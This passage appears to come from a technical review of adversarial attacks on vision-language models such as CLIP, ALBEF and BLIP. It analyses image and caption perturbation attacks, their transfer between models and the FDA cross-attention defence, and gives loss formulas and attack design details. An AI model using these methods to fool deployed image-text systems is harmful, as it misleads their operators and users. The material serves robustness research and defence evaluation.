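The last column of the example table shows this too. Random noise on the captions rarely points in the most damaging direction, and its effect grows with the distance to the image. An attacker who controls the image only has to move its embedding by 0.1 to cross the boundary, regardless of the gap. The image encoder hasn't changed, so the same pixel change has the same effect.

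The results of one pixel attack fit this prediction. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) used PGD to move images towards the text embedding of a wrong class, with an extra term that controls where the image lands along the gap. The attack had full access to the encoders and a budget of 32/255, sixteen times the usual 2/255. With or without the extra term, it made CLIP ViT-B/32 choose the intended wrong class for all 350 test images. Position along the gap therefore made no visible difference on this ranking task, although a 100% success rate would hide a small effect.

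Controlling the embedding's position along the gap did matter when another network wrote a caption from the embedding. Sawai and Zhou counted an attack as successful if the intended class was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption. Controlling the position raised the success rate from 44.0% to 57.4% with one captioning network and from 55.7% to 64.9% with another. A captioning network uses the embedding itself rather than its distances to a fixed list, so a shift along the gap can change the caption. The attack worked best when the embedding stayed on the image side, where clean images lie.

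Sawai and Zhou didn't repeat the attack after closing the gap. Their results concern where an attacker should place an image in an existing space, and don't show whether a model trained to have no gap would be more robust. Such a model would have different encoders, so the argument about moving captions after training wouldn't apply to it.

### Matching, masking and captioning losses

The attack papers discussed so far don't isolate the effect of image-text matching, masked language modelling or BLIP's captioning loss on robustness. They test attacks on finished models that were trained with several losses together.

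The ALBEF paper comes close to providing the models needed to answer this question. Li and colleagues trained one version with only the matching and masking losses, and another with the contrastive loss added. Adding it raised accuracy on visual entailment from 77.1% to 79.2%, but they tested only clean inputs. Running the same attack on both versions would show whether the contrastive loss makes ALBEF more fragile.

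The other losses could plausibly make a model more robust. ALBEF's matching loss trains the model to reject wrong captions that are similar to the right one, and attackers usually exploit the same near misses. This could widen the margin between right and wrong captions, but the training pairs are real images and captions, so they may not prepare the model for changes optimised to fool it.

Masked language modelling might help against caption attacks. ALBEF selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces a tenth of those with random words, so a ten-token caption has about a 14% chance of containing at least one random replacement. This gives the model some practice with captions that contain a wrong word. BERT-Attack succeeds less often on ALBEF and TCL than on CLIP, which has no masking loss. But the text encoders of ALBEF and TCL also start from BERT, which had already learned from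 masked text, and that alone could explain the difference.

In tests by Tian and colleagues, untargeted PGD succeeded slightly more often on BLIP than on ALBEF. BLIP replaces ALBEF's masking loss with a captioning loss, but it also fuses text and images differently and learns from cleaned captions, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of changing the loss.

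## Does a fusion encoder protect a model?

A fusion encoder gives little protection against a strong attack. In retrieval, an attack that ignores ALBEF's fusion encoder still lowers R@1 on Flickr30K from 95.9 to 0.7. In tasks that rely on the fusion encoder's output, the damage ranges from moderate to almost total, and much of the variation seems to come from how well the attack fits the task.

### Why it might help, and why it might not

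In retrieval, the fusion encoder checks the shortlisted captions a second time, a step CLIP lacks. If an attacker has moved only the [CLS] embedding of the bus photo, its patch embeddings may still represent a bus, and the word "bus" in the caption directs attention to them. The matching score could then correct the ranking.

However, the fusion encoder never receives the pixels, only the image encoder's output. If an attack made the patch embeddings of the bus photo identical to those of a bowl of soup, no fusion encoder could tell the two photos apart. It also gives the attacker something more to target, because anyone with the weights can compute gradients through it. And in retrieval it scores only the captions on the shortlist:

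$$\text{R@1} = P(\text{a right caption is on the shortlist}) \times P(\text{it ranks first} \mid \text{it is on the shortlist})$$

A perfect fusion encoder would raise the second factor to 1, but R@1 could still be no higher than the first.

### An attack that ignores the fusion encoder

Zheng and colleagues tested this with their feature guidance attack (FGA), which moves an image away from its own captions and towards the nearest wrong ones. They ran the attack on only ALBEF's separate image and text encoders, then ran retrieval with the full model as usual. The table gives the results for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with CLIP's ViT version for comparison.

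| Model and image attack | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, none | 95.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ALBEF, feature deviation, 10 steps | 47.4 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| ALBEF, feature guidance, 1 step | 38.0 | 58.0 | 65.3 |
| ALBEF, feature guidance, 10 steps | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| CLIP, feature guidance, 10 steps | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The deviation attack is weak enough to leave some correct captions on the shortlist, which shows how the fusion encoder ranks them. A correct caption is in the top ten but not first for 24.0% of the photos, compared with 4.1% without an attack. ALBEF takes its top ten from the shortlist, so in all these cases the fusion encoder scored the correct caption but ranked a wrong one above it. The fusion encoder therefore often fails even when the attacker doesn't target it. It may also have moved a correct caption to first place for some photos, but Zheng and colleagues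 don't report the rankings before the second stage.

With ten steps of guidance, R@10 is 1.1%, about what a random ranking would give. Each photo has five correct captions among 5,000, so a random top ten would include at least one of them 1.0% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the correct captions no longer reach the shortlist. After the attack on ALBEF, 11 of the 1,000 photos have a correct caption in the top ten, and for seven of them it comes first. On CLIP, which has no second stage, 16 photos have a correct caption in the top ten, but none has one in first place. So when a correct caption reaches ALBEF's fusion encoder, the model still seems to rank it first fairly often. Eleven photos are too few to be sure, though, and the fusion encoder might also be pushing many correct captions that reach the shortlist far down the ranking.

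A direct test would be to add each photo's five captions to its shortlist after the attack. This would take little compute, at most 5,000 extra passes through the fusion encoder for the whole test set. R@1 would then depend on the fusion encoder alone. If R@1 recovered, a longer shortlist would be a defence against attacks of this kind, though it would take a lot of compute. An attacker could respond by targeting the fusion encoder as well.

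### The best target depends on the task

Retrieval uses both the separate embeddings and the fused one, but visual entailment and visual grounding use only the fused one and have no shortlist. In visual entailment, a classifier uses the fused [CLS] embedding to choose one of three answers. In visual grounding, ALBEF computes a heat map from the matching score to locate the object that a phrase describes.

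Zhang and colleagues measured how much image attacks targeting different embeddings reduce ALBEF's performance on three tasks. The retrieval figures are drops in R@1. Each task uses a different measure, so the figures can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Separate embedding, [CLS] | Separate embedding, full sequence | Fused embedding, [CLS] | Fused embedding, full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
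| Text retrieval, Flickr30K | 48.7 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 60.0 |
| Visual entailment | 25.5 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 42.3 |
| Visual grounding, validation set | 5.3 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 |

For retrieval, the fused [CLS] embedding is by far the worst target to attack, even though the matching score comes from it. An attack on it isn't aimed at the image's own [CLS] embedding, so the shortlist chosen with that embedding probably stays much the same. The attack also only moves the fused embedding away from its starting point, which doesn't necessarily make the pair look mismatched. For entailment and grounding, the order reverses, and the image's own [CLS] embedding is the worst target because these tasks don't compare it with anything. It affects the answer only as one of hundreds of tokens that the fusion encoder attends to.

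Attacks on a full sequence work well in all three tasks. They corrupt the patches, which every later step depends on. This supports the idea that the fusion encoder is only as reliable as the features it receives. Testing a fused model only with attacks on the image's [CLS] embedding can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Results by task when FGA targets the fused embedding

Zheng and colleagues also ran FGA through the fusion encoder. They tested ALBEF on three tasks and BEiT-3 on visual reasoning, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photos. The table gives accuracy in percent, at the usual attack budget of 2/255 for the image and one word for the text.

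| Task | No attack | One word changed | Image, deviation | Image, FGA | Image and word, FGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entailment (ALBEF) | 79.9 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Question answering (ALBEF) | 75.8 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Visual grounding (ALBEF) | 58.4 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 36.5 | 34.1 |
| Visual reasoning (BEiT-3) | 83.5 | 69.6 | 63.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Accuracy collapses in the two tasks where the attack's loss more directly opposes the right answer, and holds up in the other two. If the fusion encoder protected the model, it should do so in all four.

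Entailment and visual reasoning are simple classification tasks, so FGA can push the fused embedding directly away from the correct answer. Guessing would be right about a third of the time in entailment and half the time in visual reasoning, so accuracies of 5.7% and 0.9% mean the attack reliably produces wrong answers.

In question answering, ALBEF generates an answer from 3,128 candidates. Zheng and colleagues attacked it less directly, by moving the embedding away from the model's own prediction rather than from the correct answer. When the prediction was already wrong, this could help the model. Their formula also takes the prediction from the attacked image rather than the clean one. If their code does the same, once the attack produces a wrong answer, the next step moves the embedding away from that answer and perhaps back to the right one.

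Some questions, such as yes/no questions, are also easy to answer correctly by luck. In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (2024), Guan, Ding and colleagues attacked the image and the question together in four other fused models. Three of the models still answered between 23% and 40% of yes/no questions correctly, but none of the four answered more than 3.5% of questions about colour correctly.

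Changing one word of the question does more damage than FGA does through the image. But *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the questions in this dataset average only about six words. Replacing one word often changes the question's meaning, so some answers counted as wrong may be right for the new question.

In grounding, the attack lowers the score for how well the phrase matches the photo, but ALBEF chooses an object by ranking a set of ready-made boxes according to where a heat map is strongest. The score can fall without moving the map's peak to another box, so ALBEF can still pick the right object.

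This mismatch is clear in a patch attack by Zheng and colleagues, which altered only 2% of the image area, at a random location, but allowed much larger changes there. Entailment accuracy fell to 5.2%, about as low as under the ordinary attack, while grounding accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The patch gives the attacker enough control over the fused embedding to change a classifier's answer, but not enough to move the heat map.

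A larger perturbation budget doesn't strengthen the attack much either. In tests by Tian and colleagues, untargeted PGD lowered ALBEF's grounding accuracy on one test set from 65.9% to 48.5% at 2/255, and to 44.5% at 4/255. An attack whose loss targets the heat map or the final choice of box would test grounding more fairly. Until someone runs that test, we can infer little from the remaining accuracy about what the fusion encoder contributes.

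### A defence inside cross-attention

Tian and colleagues treat cross-attention as a weak point and argue that function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", make attacks easier. Because these words appear in most captions and carry little meaning, an attacker who wants a photo to match a wrong caption can align the photo with them more easily than with a noun. In a preliminary test on ALBEF, removing function words from the captions made attacks succeed less often, while removing verbs or adjectives did not.

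Their defence, function-word de-attention (FDA), estimates what the function words alone take from the image and subtracts it. In ordinary cross-attention, one attention head computes

$$\text{Att} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q holds the words' queries, K and V hold the patches' keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector.

FDA runs a second calculation alongside this one. It masks every word of the caption that isn't on a list of 91 function words, keeping only those and the [CLS] token. For "the dog is on the beach", this leaves "the", "is", "on" and "the". The text encoder processes what remains, and the resulting queries $Q_f$ give a table of scores, with a row for each text token and a column for each patch:

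$$S_f = \frac{Q_f K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

FDA then applies the softmax to this table in two ways. Along the rows, it shows which patches each function word attends to most. Along the columns, it shows which function words respond most strongly to each patch. Multiplying by the values gives two estimates of the distraction:

$$D_{\text{patch}} = \text{softmax}_{\text{patches}}(S_f)\,V, \qquad D_{\text{word}} = \text{softmax}_{\text{words}}(S_f)\,V$$

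The last step subtracts each estimate from the ordinary output and keeps the smaller result in every coordinate:

$$\widehat{\text{Att}} = \min\big(\text{Att} - G(D_{\text{patch}}),\; \text{Att} - G(D_{\text{word}})\big) = \text{Att} - \max\big(G(D_{\text{patch}}),\, G(D_{\text{word}})\big)$$

The gate G controls how much to subtract. The second form shows that FDA always subtracts the larger of the two gated estimates.

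Tian and colleagues applied this method to six of the twelve heads in the first layer or two of the fusion encoder, then fine-tuned the models for retrieval in the usual way. The training uses no attacked images, so it takes far less compute than adversarial training. They couldn't use the method on CLIP because it has no cross-attention.

### What the defence achieves

The main tests use the same targeted attacks used to compare the undefended models. The next table gives success rates on Flickr30K at 2/255, first without the defence and then with it. "Masked APGD" is the version that hides the function words from the attack. The results are for the retrieval direction in which ALBEF's clean R@1 is 95.9.

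| Model | Clean R@1 | PGD | APGD | Masked APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 95.9 → 95.6 | 3% → 3% | 15% → 12% | 66% → 59% |
| TCL | 94.9 → 94.4 | 10% → 9% | 71% → 48% | 67% → 68% |
| BLIP | 97.2 → 96.5 | 25% → 8% | 63% → 19% | 50% → 41% |

FDA lowers clean R@1 by less than one point. Tian and colleagues report that it reduces attack success by an average of 18% on ALBEF, 13% on TCL and 53% on BLIP. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 0.71% to 0.35% in one of the PGD tests counts as about 50%, although the attack rarely succeeded even without FDA.

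An attacker would use whichever attack works best, and by that standard only BLIP benefits much from a fusion encoder. The attack success rate falls from 66% to 59% on ALBEF, from 71% to 68% on TCL and from 63% to 41% on BLIP. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, it falls from 81% to 76% on ALBEF and from 86% to 61% on BLIP, but rises from 82% to 86% on TCL.

Even BLIP's figures need some caution, because its detailed undefended results under APGD show the target in first place more often than in the top five, which is impossible. The results for the opposite direction of retrieval don't have this problem, and there the strongest attack's success falls from 60% to 35%, so the improvement isn't just a reporting error.

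### Why masking a few words makes ALBEF look fragile

APGD succeeds 14.7% of the time on undefended ALBEF, but 65.9% of the time when the function words are hidden from the attack. Plain APGD had got stuck, as the white-box comparison suggested, so ALBEF appeared resistant at least partly because the attack was weak.

With plain APGD, the target ranked first in 14.6% of cases and in the top five in 15.7%, so there were almost no near misses. If ALBEF were resisting a working attack, the target should often rank near the top without ranking first. With masking, it ranked first in 50.1% of cases and in the top five in 81.9%, which fits that expectation.

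Tian and colleagues don't investigate the cause. One possible cause is a flat loss. If the model is almost certain that a photo and a wrong caption don't match, small changes to the pixels hardly affect the score, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker. Hiding some of the words could let the attacker compute the gradient at a point where it is useful.

ALBEF shows no unusual resistance to untargeted attacks. At 2/255, plain APGD succeeds 75% of the time and the masked version 71%. Masking makes a large difference only where plain APGD fails.

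Hiding function words weakens attacks on TCL and BLIP, but it makes the attack on ALBEF more than four times as successful. The ALBEF result also fits poorly with the idea behind the defence. If function words are the easiest way to attack a model, hiding them should weaken the attack on ALBEF too.

Tian and colleagues also tried subtracting attention to adjectives instead of function words. Attack success fell by 15%, compared with 23% for function words and 9% for determiners alone. Adjectives carry meaning, so some of the benefit may come from the subtraction itself rather than the choice of words. These averages leave out the masked attack, the only one of the three that works well on ALBEF.

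### Is the adaptive test strong enough?

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Such attacks matter because many defences only hinder standard attacks, without making the model harder to fool. Tian and colleagues gave their attacks full access to the defended model and used the masked attack as the adaptive one. This is better than testing only standard attacks, and it exposed most of the weakness in ALBEF and TCL. But the masked attack is a single, simple change, and several results suggest that stronger attacks would do better.

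Defended BLIP shows the same warning sign as undefended ALBEF. In one direction of retrieval, APGD at 2/255 puts the target first 14.1% of the time and in the top five 15.7%. Doubling the budget raises these only to 16.8% and 17.3%. The defence may therefore have caused APGD to get stuck. If so, much of the apparent improvement against that attack isn't real robustness. The masked attack does better on BLIP, at 32% and 42%, but there is no evidence that it is close to the best possible attack.

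Tian and colleagues also tried the subtraction in ALBEF's text encoder. The masked attack's average success fell from 62% to 8%, while plain APGD's rose from 15% to 22%. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 55% when the subtraction was in the fusion encoder. But Tian and colleagues averaged relative changes, and by that measure the text-encoder version was worse than no defence. They may have rejected a much more robust model, but it seems more likely that the masked attack fails when the defence is in a different place, which would make it an unreliable test.

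The most obvious missing test is an attack that bypasses the fusion encoder. FDA changes the cross-attention, but ALBEF still makes its shortlist from the separate image and text embeddings. FGA brings R@1 down to 0.7 using only those embeddings, and FDA's subtraction would not stop it. Fine-tuning with FDA might change the image encoder a little, but it doesn't train that encoder to resist attacks.

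There are also no results for FDA alone against untargeted attacks. Tian and colleagues tested FDA against these attacks only in combination with adversarial fine-tuning, where adding it lowered the average attack success rate by less than five points in every retrieval test.

FDA reportedly removes more than 90% of attack success in visual grounding, but the attacks had little success even without it. On one test set, undefended ALBEF already chose the attacker's target box for 10.4% of the clean images, and APGD raised this by only ten percentage points. Doubling the attack budget didn't raise it any further. FDA may still fail against a more effective attack.

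A convincing evaluation would include FGA, several random starts and different losses. It would also raise the attack budget until almost every attack succeeded, to show that nothing was blocking the optimisation. Without these tests, the results support a modest benefit on BLIP against the attacks Tian and colleagues tried, and very little benefit on ALBEF or TCL.

### Other ways to fuse images and text

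Some fused models use cross-attention, while others join the image and text tokens into one sequence and process it with self-attention alone. If cross-attention made a model especially vulnerable or robust, the two kinds should differ under attack.

Guan and colleagues compared two models that use a single sequence for image and text, ViLT and VisualBERT, with two that have separate streams joined by cross-attention, LXMERT and VLE. Their attack concentrates its changes on the patches and words that it estimates matter most to the answer. To estimate this, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer with respect to that weight, keeps the positive values and combines them across layers.

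On visual question answering, image changes of up to 8/255 succeeded 58% of the time on ViLT, 53% on VisualBERT, 56% on LXMERT and 53% on VLE. Guan and colleagues conclude that the type of fusion does not significantly affect robustness. VLE looks the most fragile in some of their results, but those allowed changes of up to 14/255.

Models with cross-attention may also rely more on text. Attacks that changed three words succeeded 59% of the time on LXMERT and 66% on VLE, which both use cross-attention, against 51% on ViLT and 38% on VisualBERT. But three words are about half of a typical question, and when only one word was changed, VisualBERT was slightly more fragile than VLE. The four models also have different image encoders, and VLE has a different text encoder, so fusion may not explain the gap.

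If cross-attention were a particular weakness, an attack guided by attention should beat one that ignores it. On LXMERT, the attention-guided attack succeeded 80% of the time in question answering, compared with 94% for plain PGD combined with BERT-Attack. On the other three models, the guided attack beat the best simple combination by 3 to 8 points.

The results from Yin and colleagues are better evidence that fusion layers give an attacker another target. Their attacker has the public, pretrained version of a model and attacks a fine-tuned copy, which the attacker can query without knowing its weights. The attack alters the image so that the features in every block of both the image encoder and the transformer that combines image and text differ as much as possible from their clean values. If this fails, the attacker also changes words in the text.

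Yin and colleagues tested attacks on two other fused models, OFA and UniTAB, targeting the image encoder alone, the combining transformer alone, or both. The better single target depended on the task, but attacking both generally worked best. The extra layers can therefore help an attacker, even when the fine-tuned model's weights are secret.

The full method succeeded on 49% of questions for BLIP and 78% for ViLT. BLIP's cross-attention might contribute to this difference, but the models also differ in size, data and training. The rates probably overstate the damage, because a changed answer can still be correct. Crowd workers judged 650 of ViLT's answers after the attack and called only 287 (44%) definitely wrong.

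Yin and colleagues' grounding results also suggest that ALBEF's resilience in that task isn't typical of fused models. They tested UniTAB and OFA, which generate the coordinates of a box instead of choosing from ready-made boxes. On RefCOCO+, the dataset Zheng and colleagues used for ALBEF, image changes alone made UniTAB fail 91% of the time and OFA 46%. The attacks and settings differ from those on ALBEF, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a fusion stage doesn't make grounding safe in general.

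## Why does an attack made on one model work on some of the others and not on the rest?

Attacks usually transfer best between closely related models. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture, and attacks transfer between them more often than between either one and CLIP. Attacks also seem to transfer more easily from ALBEF to CLIP than from CLIP to ALBEF, but most of that difference comes from altered captions, which mislead CLIP more often whichever model the attacker used to choose the words. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 transfer between model families far more often than older attacks do.

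### The transfer matrix

Lu and colleagues built SGA attacks on each of four models and tested them on the other three. SGA changes both the image and one word of the caption, here within the usual perturbation limits. The table gives success rates on Flickr30K, first for text retrieval and then for image retrieval. The diagonal shows the results when an attack is tested on the same model it was built on.

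| Source | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 97% / 97% | 45% / 55% | 33% / 44% | 35% / 47% |
| TCL | 49% / 60% | 98% / 99% | 34% / 45% | 38% / 48% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 13% / 27% | 16% / 31% | 99% / 99% | 39% / 48% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 11% / 25% | 15% / 29% | 31% / 42% | 99% / 99% |

In text retrieval, every attack succeeds less than half as often on another model as on the one it was built on. Lu and colleagues also observe that attacks transfer more easily from fused models to aligned ones than the reverse. 33% of attacks built on ALBEF work on CLIP's ViT version, but only 13% of those built on CLIP's ViT version work on ALBEF. On COCO, the rates are 57% and 33%.

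This could mean that attacks on fused models are more general, or that CLIP is easier to mislead, since a success rate depends on the target as well as the source. CLIP's ResNet version fails almost as often under attacks made on ALBEF (35%) as under attacks made on CLIP's ViT version (39%), which shares its training data and objective.

### One replaced word does most of the work

BERT-Attack replaces one word of the caption and leaves the photo alone. The next table gives its success rates in text retrieval on Flickr30K.

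| Source | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 12% | 13% | 29% | 33% |
| TCL | 12% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 10% | 12% | 28% | 30% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 9% | 12% | 27% | 30% |

Success here depends much more on the target model than on the source model used to make the attack. The average success rate across the four targets is between 20% and 22% for every source, while the average across the four sources ranges from 10% on ALBEF to 32% on CLIP's ResNet version. A word chosen using ALBEF misleads CLIP's ViT version 29.3% of the time, slightly more often than a word chosen with full access to CLIP itself (28.3%).

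Word-replacement attacks likely transfer in part because BERT supplies only ten candidates for one word, so attacks made on different models may often produce similar replacements. A new word can also change the sentence's meaning, which affects any model that understands the sentence.

Most of SGA's success in transferring from ALBEF to CLIP could therefore come from changing the caption. In text retrieval, SGA succeeds 33% of the time, only four points more than BERT-Attack, which replaces a single word. Co-Attack succeeds less often than BERT-Attack, at 24%, and the word it chooses to suit ALBEF's fused embedding works against CLIP only 21% of the time. In image retrieval, SGA's 44.2% is slightly below the 45.2% from running PGD and BERT-Attack separately.

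Lu and colleagues also ran SGA on the image alone and on the caption alone. When attacks made on ALBEF are tried on CLIP's ViT version, the caption attack succeeds 27% of the time and the image attack 11%. In the opposite direction, the rates are 8% and 4%. The gap between the two directions is 19 points for captions and 7 for images, compared with 20 when SGA alters both. The separate gaps sum to more than 20 because either change can cause the same mistake, but the caption clearly matters more.

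### Why altered captions mislead CLIP more often

CLIP may fail more often because, without fine-tuning for retrieval, its correct answers have narrower margins. A word chosen using ALBEF pushes every correct caption out of first place for 29% of the photos that CLIP's ViT version originally got right, but out of the top ten for only 6% of the photos that had one there. In most of CLIP's failures, then, a correct caption stays in the top ten, which supports this explanation. The corresponding rates for ALBEF are 12% and 1%.

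It may also matter that ALBEF's and TCL's text encoders were initialized from BERT, which supplies BERT-Attack's replacement words. Fine-tuning CLIP on Flickr30K and repeating BERT-Attack would help separate these causes. If CLIP's failure rate fell to about 12%, the asymmetry would have little to do with contrastive training or the lack of a fusion encoder. If it stayed near 29%, CLIP's text encoder would be the more likely cause, and a more robust text encoder should reduce the asymmetry.

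### Resizing may explain much of the image transfer

Image attacks also transfer better from ALBEF to CLIP than in the other direction. PGD on ALBEF's [CLS] embedding misleads CLIP's ViT version 9.0% of the time, while PGD on that version of CLIP misleads ALBEF 2.5% of the time. But ALBEF takes 384-pixel images and CLIP takes 224-pixel ones, so Lu and colleagues had to resize each attacked image before testing it on the other model.

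Resizing can weaken an attack. Shrinking a photo from 384 to 224 pixels per side merges about 2.9 old pixels into each new one. If the perturbations to those old pixels have random signs, averaging leaves about 58% of the original strength. The patches also no longer line up, because ALBEF divides the photo into a 24 by 24 grid and CLIP into a 14 by 14 grid. SGA partly avoids these problems by optimising over several image sizes.

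On the other hand, resizing changes the photo slightly even without an attack, which can change the model's answer when its top scores are close. The success rate would then include a mistake that the perturbation didn't cause.

Two comparisons suggest that this background error is large. Lu and colleagues ran eight versions of the image attack on ALBEF and TCL, each targeting a different embedding. Success on the source model ranged from 31% to 78%, but success on CLIP's ViT version stayed between 7% and 9%. If the perturbations caused most of CLIP's mistakes, the attacks that were stronger on the source model should have caused more of them.

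The other comparison is with the PGD results in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, which apparently come from four times the budget. The paper states a budget of 8/255 only for its own attack, but PGD's success rate on ALBEF rises from 52% to 92%, which fits a similar increase in PGD's budget. However, when PGD attacks made on ALBEF are tried on CLIP's ViT version, their success rate rises only from 9% to 11%. Between the two versions of CLIP, where no resizing is necessary, it rises from 5% to 13% when the attack is made on the ViT version.

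Fang and colleagues give a more extreme example of image processing that inflates an attack's success rate. When they used a diffusion model to clean attacked photos before giving them to another model, X-VLM, the success rate rose from 21% to 66%, apparently because the cleaning removed details that X-VLM needed.

A control would be to resize clean photos in the same way and count the mistakes. If resizing alone gave an error rate of about 7% on CLIP and 2% on ALBEF, ordinary PGD would barely transfer in either direction, and little of the asymmetry in image attacks would remain to be explained. SGA's image attack would still have a few percentage points of real transfer.

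### Why ALBEF and TCL don't share more weaknesses

ALBEF and TCL have the same layers and take images of the same size, yet PGD transfers from ALBEF to TCL only 3% of the time. An attack exploits exactly how a network's output changes with each pixel, which depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture.

A simple calculation shows how much can be lost. Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the gradients of the attacker's loss on the source and the target. For a perturbation that changes every value by ε in the direction that suits the source, the loss on the target rises by approximately

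$$\Delta L_T \approx \epsilon \sum_i g_{T,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{S,i})$$

If all entries of $g_T$ have the same magnitude and a share q of them have the same sign as in $g_S$, the transferred attack achieves a fraction 2q − 1 of the increase that an attack designed for the target would achieve. This fraction is 10% when 55% of the signs agree and zero when half agree. Two models can therefore have fairly similar gradients and still share few adversarial examples at a small budget.

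Averaging the gradient over several steps should make an attack depend less on details of the model it was made on. Lu and colleagues tried this by adding momentum to Co-Attack. For attacks made on ALBEF, the success rate rose from 15% to 25% on TCL but only from 24% to 25% on the ViT version of CLIP, and it fell from 77% to 65% on ALBEF itself. Attacks with momentum therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that ALBEF shares with TCL but not with CLIP.

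#### Other correct captions can rescue the answer

Co-Attack targets only one caption per photo, so the photos it alters can still match another correct caption in the target model. Lu and colleagues describe these photos as drifting towards the unused captions. They designed SGA to address this problem.

The overall success rate understates how often the attack on the chosen caption carries over. When a photo no longer matched that caption in ALBEF, it also failed to match that caption in TCL 41% of the time. Co-Attack's overall success rate on TCL was only 15%, because another correct caption often still ranked first.

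Even within ALBEF, Co-Attack affects captions unevenly. After the attack, a photo's highest-ranked correct caption ranks about 600th out of 5,000 on average, and its lowest-ranked one about 2,400th. A caption that is only moderately far from the photo in ALBEF may be close to it in TCL.

"Drift" may be the wrong word, though, because the counts don't show that the photo moved closer to these captions. It presumably matched them before the attack too, and the attack may just have failed to move it away.

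Using all five captions, as SGA does, helps attacks transfer mainly between related models. In TCL, it reduces the share of photos that still match another caption from 51% to 29%. The share falls only from 41% to 35% in CLIP's ViT version, and from 43% to 39% in the ResNet version. Unused captions therefore don't explain most of the difficulty of transferring attacks between model families.

### Universal perturbations

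A universal perturbation has to work on many photos, so it can't depend on the details of any one of them, but it may still depend on the source model. To study this, Fang and colleagues developed C-PGC, which trains a generator to turn fixed random noise into one image pattern and one replacement word.

The image part uses a reversed contrastive loss. For a photo v with captions $t_j$, the attacker also takes the captions $t'_j$ of a very different photo. The loss, averaged over the training photos, is

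$$L_{\text{CL}} = \ln \frac{\sum_{i,j} s(v_i+\delta,\,t_j)}{\sum_{i,j} s(v_i+\delta,\,t_j) + \sum_{i,j} s(v_i+\delta,\,t'_j)}, \qquad s(v,t) = e^{\cos(E_I(v),E_T(t))/\tau}$$

where the $v_i$ are resized and slightly noisy copies of the photo, δ is the pattern and τ is 0.1. The generator learns to minimise this loss, which pushes the photo away from its own captions and towards the wrong ones.

For example, suppose there is one caption of each kind. If the photo has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.1 to the wrong one, the loss is −0.02. If a pattern changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.3, the loss falls to −1.31.

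A second loss, with a weight of 0.1, moves each photo's embedding away from its clean position. During training, the generator also receives the photo's caption embeddings through cross-attention.

FGA computes a separate perturbation for each photo and moves the photo towards the nearest wrong captions. C-PGC instead draws a random batch of captions and uses those farthest from the clean photo. When Fang and colleagues replaced these with randomly chosen captions, the attack's success rate in text retrieval on ALBEF fell from 90% to 62%. Without the contrastive loss, its success rate when transferred from ALBEF to TCL fell from 62% to 35%.

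A similar process produces the universal word, which replaces the most influential word in each caption. In the paper's examples, the universal word "luckily" replaces "safely" in one caption and "currently" in another. These changes leave most of the meaning intact, unlike replacing "bus" with "truck".

#### Transfer to and from BLIP and X-VLM

C-PGC uses an image budget of 12/255, six times the usual size, because a single pattern at 4/255 is much less effective. The table gives C-PGC's success rates in text retrieval on Flickr30K. X-VLM is another fused model, which learns to align text with visual concepts at several levels of detail.

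| Source | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | BLIP | X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90% | 62% | 43% | 45% | 21% |
| TCL | 50% | 95% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 23% | 25% | 89% | 27% | 16% |
| BLIP | 32% | 33% | 43% | 72% | 19% |
| X-VLM | 24% | 29% | 43% | 32% | 93% |

Attacks again fool CLIP's ViT version at nearly the same rate whichever model they were made on. Those made on CLIP's ResNet version succeed least often, at 41%, so a shared objective and shared training data do not help attacks transfer here.

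Fang and colleagues also tested ETU, the universal attack by Zhang, Huang and Bai, which alters only the image. ETU attacks made on each of the five other models succeeded 22% to 25% of the time on CLIP's ViT version, so captions can't be the whole explanation this time. At this budget, CLIP may be sensitive to almost any strong pattern, and resizing could add to the effect. Testing a random pattern of the same strength would show how much of the success depends on the attack.

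Whether a model is fused or aligned doesn't predict transfer well. X-VLM is a fused model, but patterns from ALBEF, TCL and BLIP work less often on it than on CLIP. Patterns made on X-VLM also work poorly on the other fused models.

Transfer also depends on the dataset. On COCO, success from ALBEF to X-VLM rises to 40%, and success from BLIP to ALBEF rises to 62%, from 32% on Flickr30K. BLIP's pattern also works better on BLIP itself, with 92% success on COCO and 72% on Flickr30K, so its poor transfer on Flickr30K may come partly from a weak attack.

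The patterns don't depend much on the photos used to train them. When Fang and colleagues trained the generator on COCO and tested it on Flickr30K, attacks made on ALBEF succeeded against TCL 59% of the time, compared with 62% when they trained it on Flickr30K.

#### X-Transfer: many CLIP models as sources

If a pattern relies on one model's peculiarities, using more source models should help it transfer. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *X-Transfer Attacks* with up to 64 CLIP encoders of different architectures, sizes and training data. Their attack uses no captions and minimises the similarity between the embeddings of each clean photo and its altered version, averaged over the selected encoders.

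Running all 64 encoders at every step would take a lot of compute, so the attack picks a few each time. It scores encoder i as

$$\text{score}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

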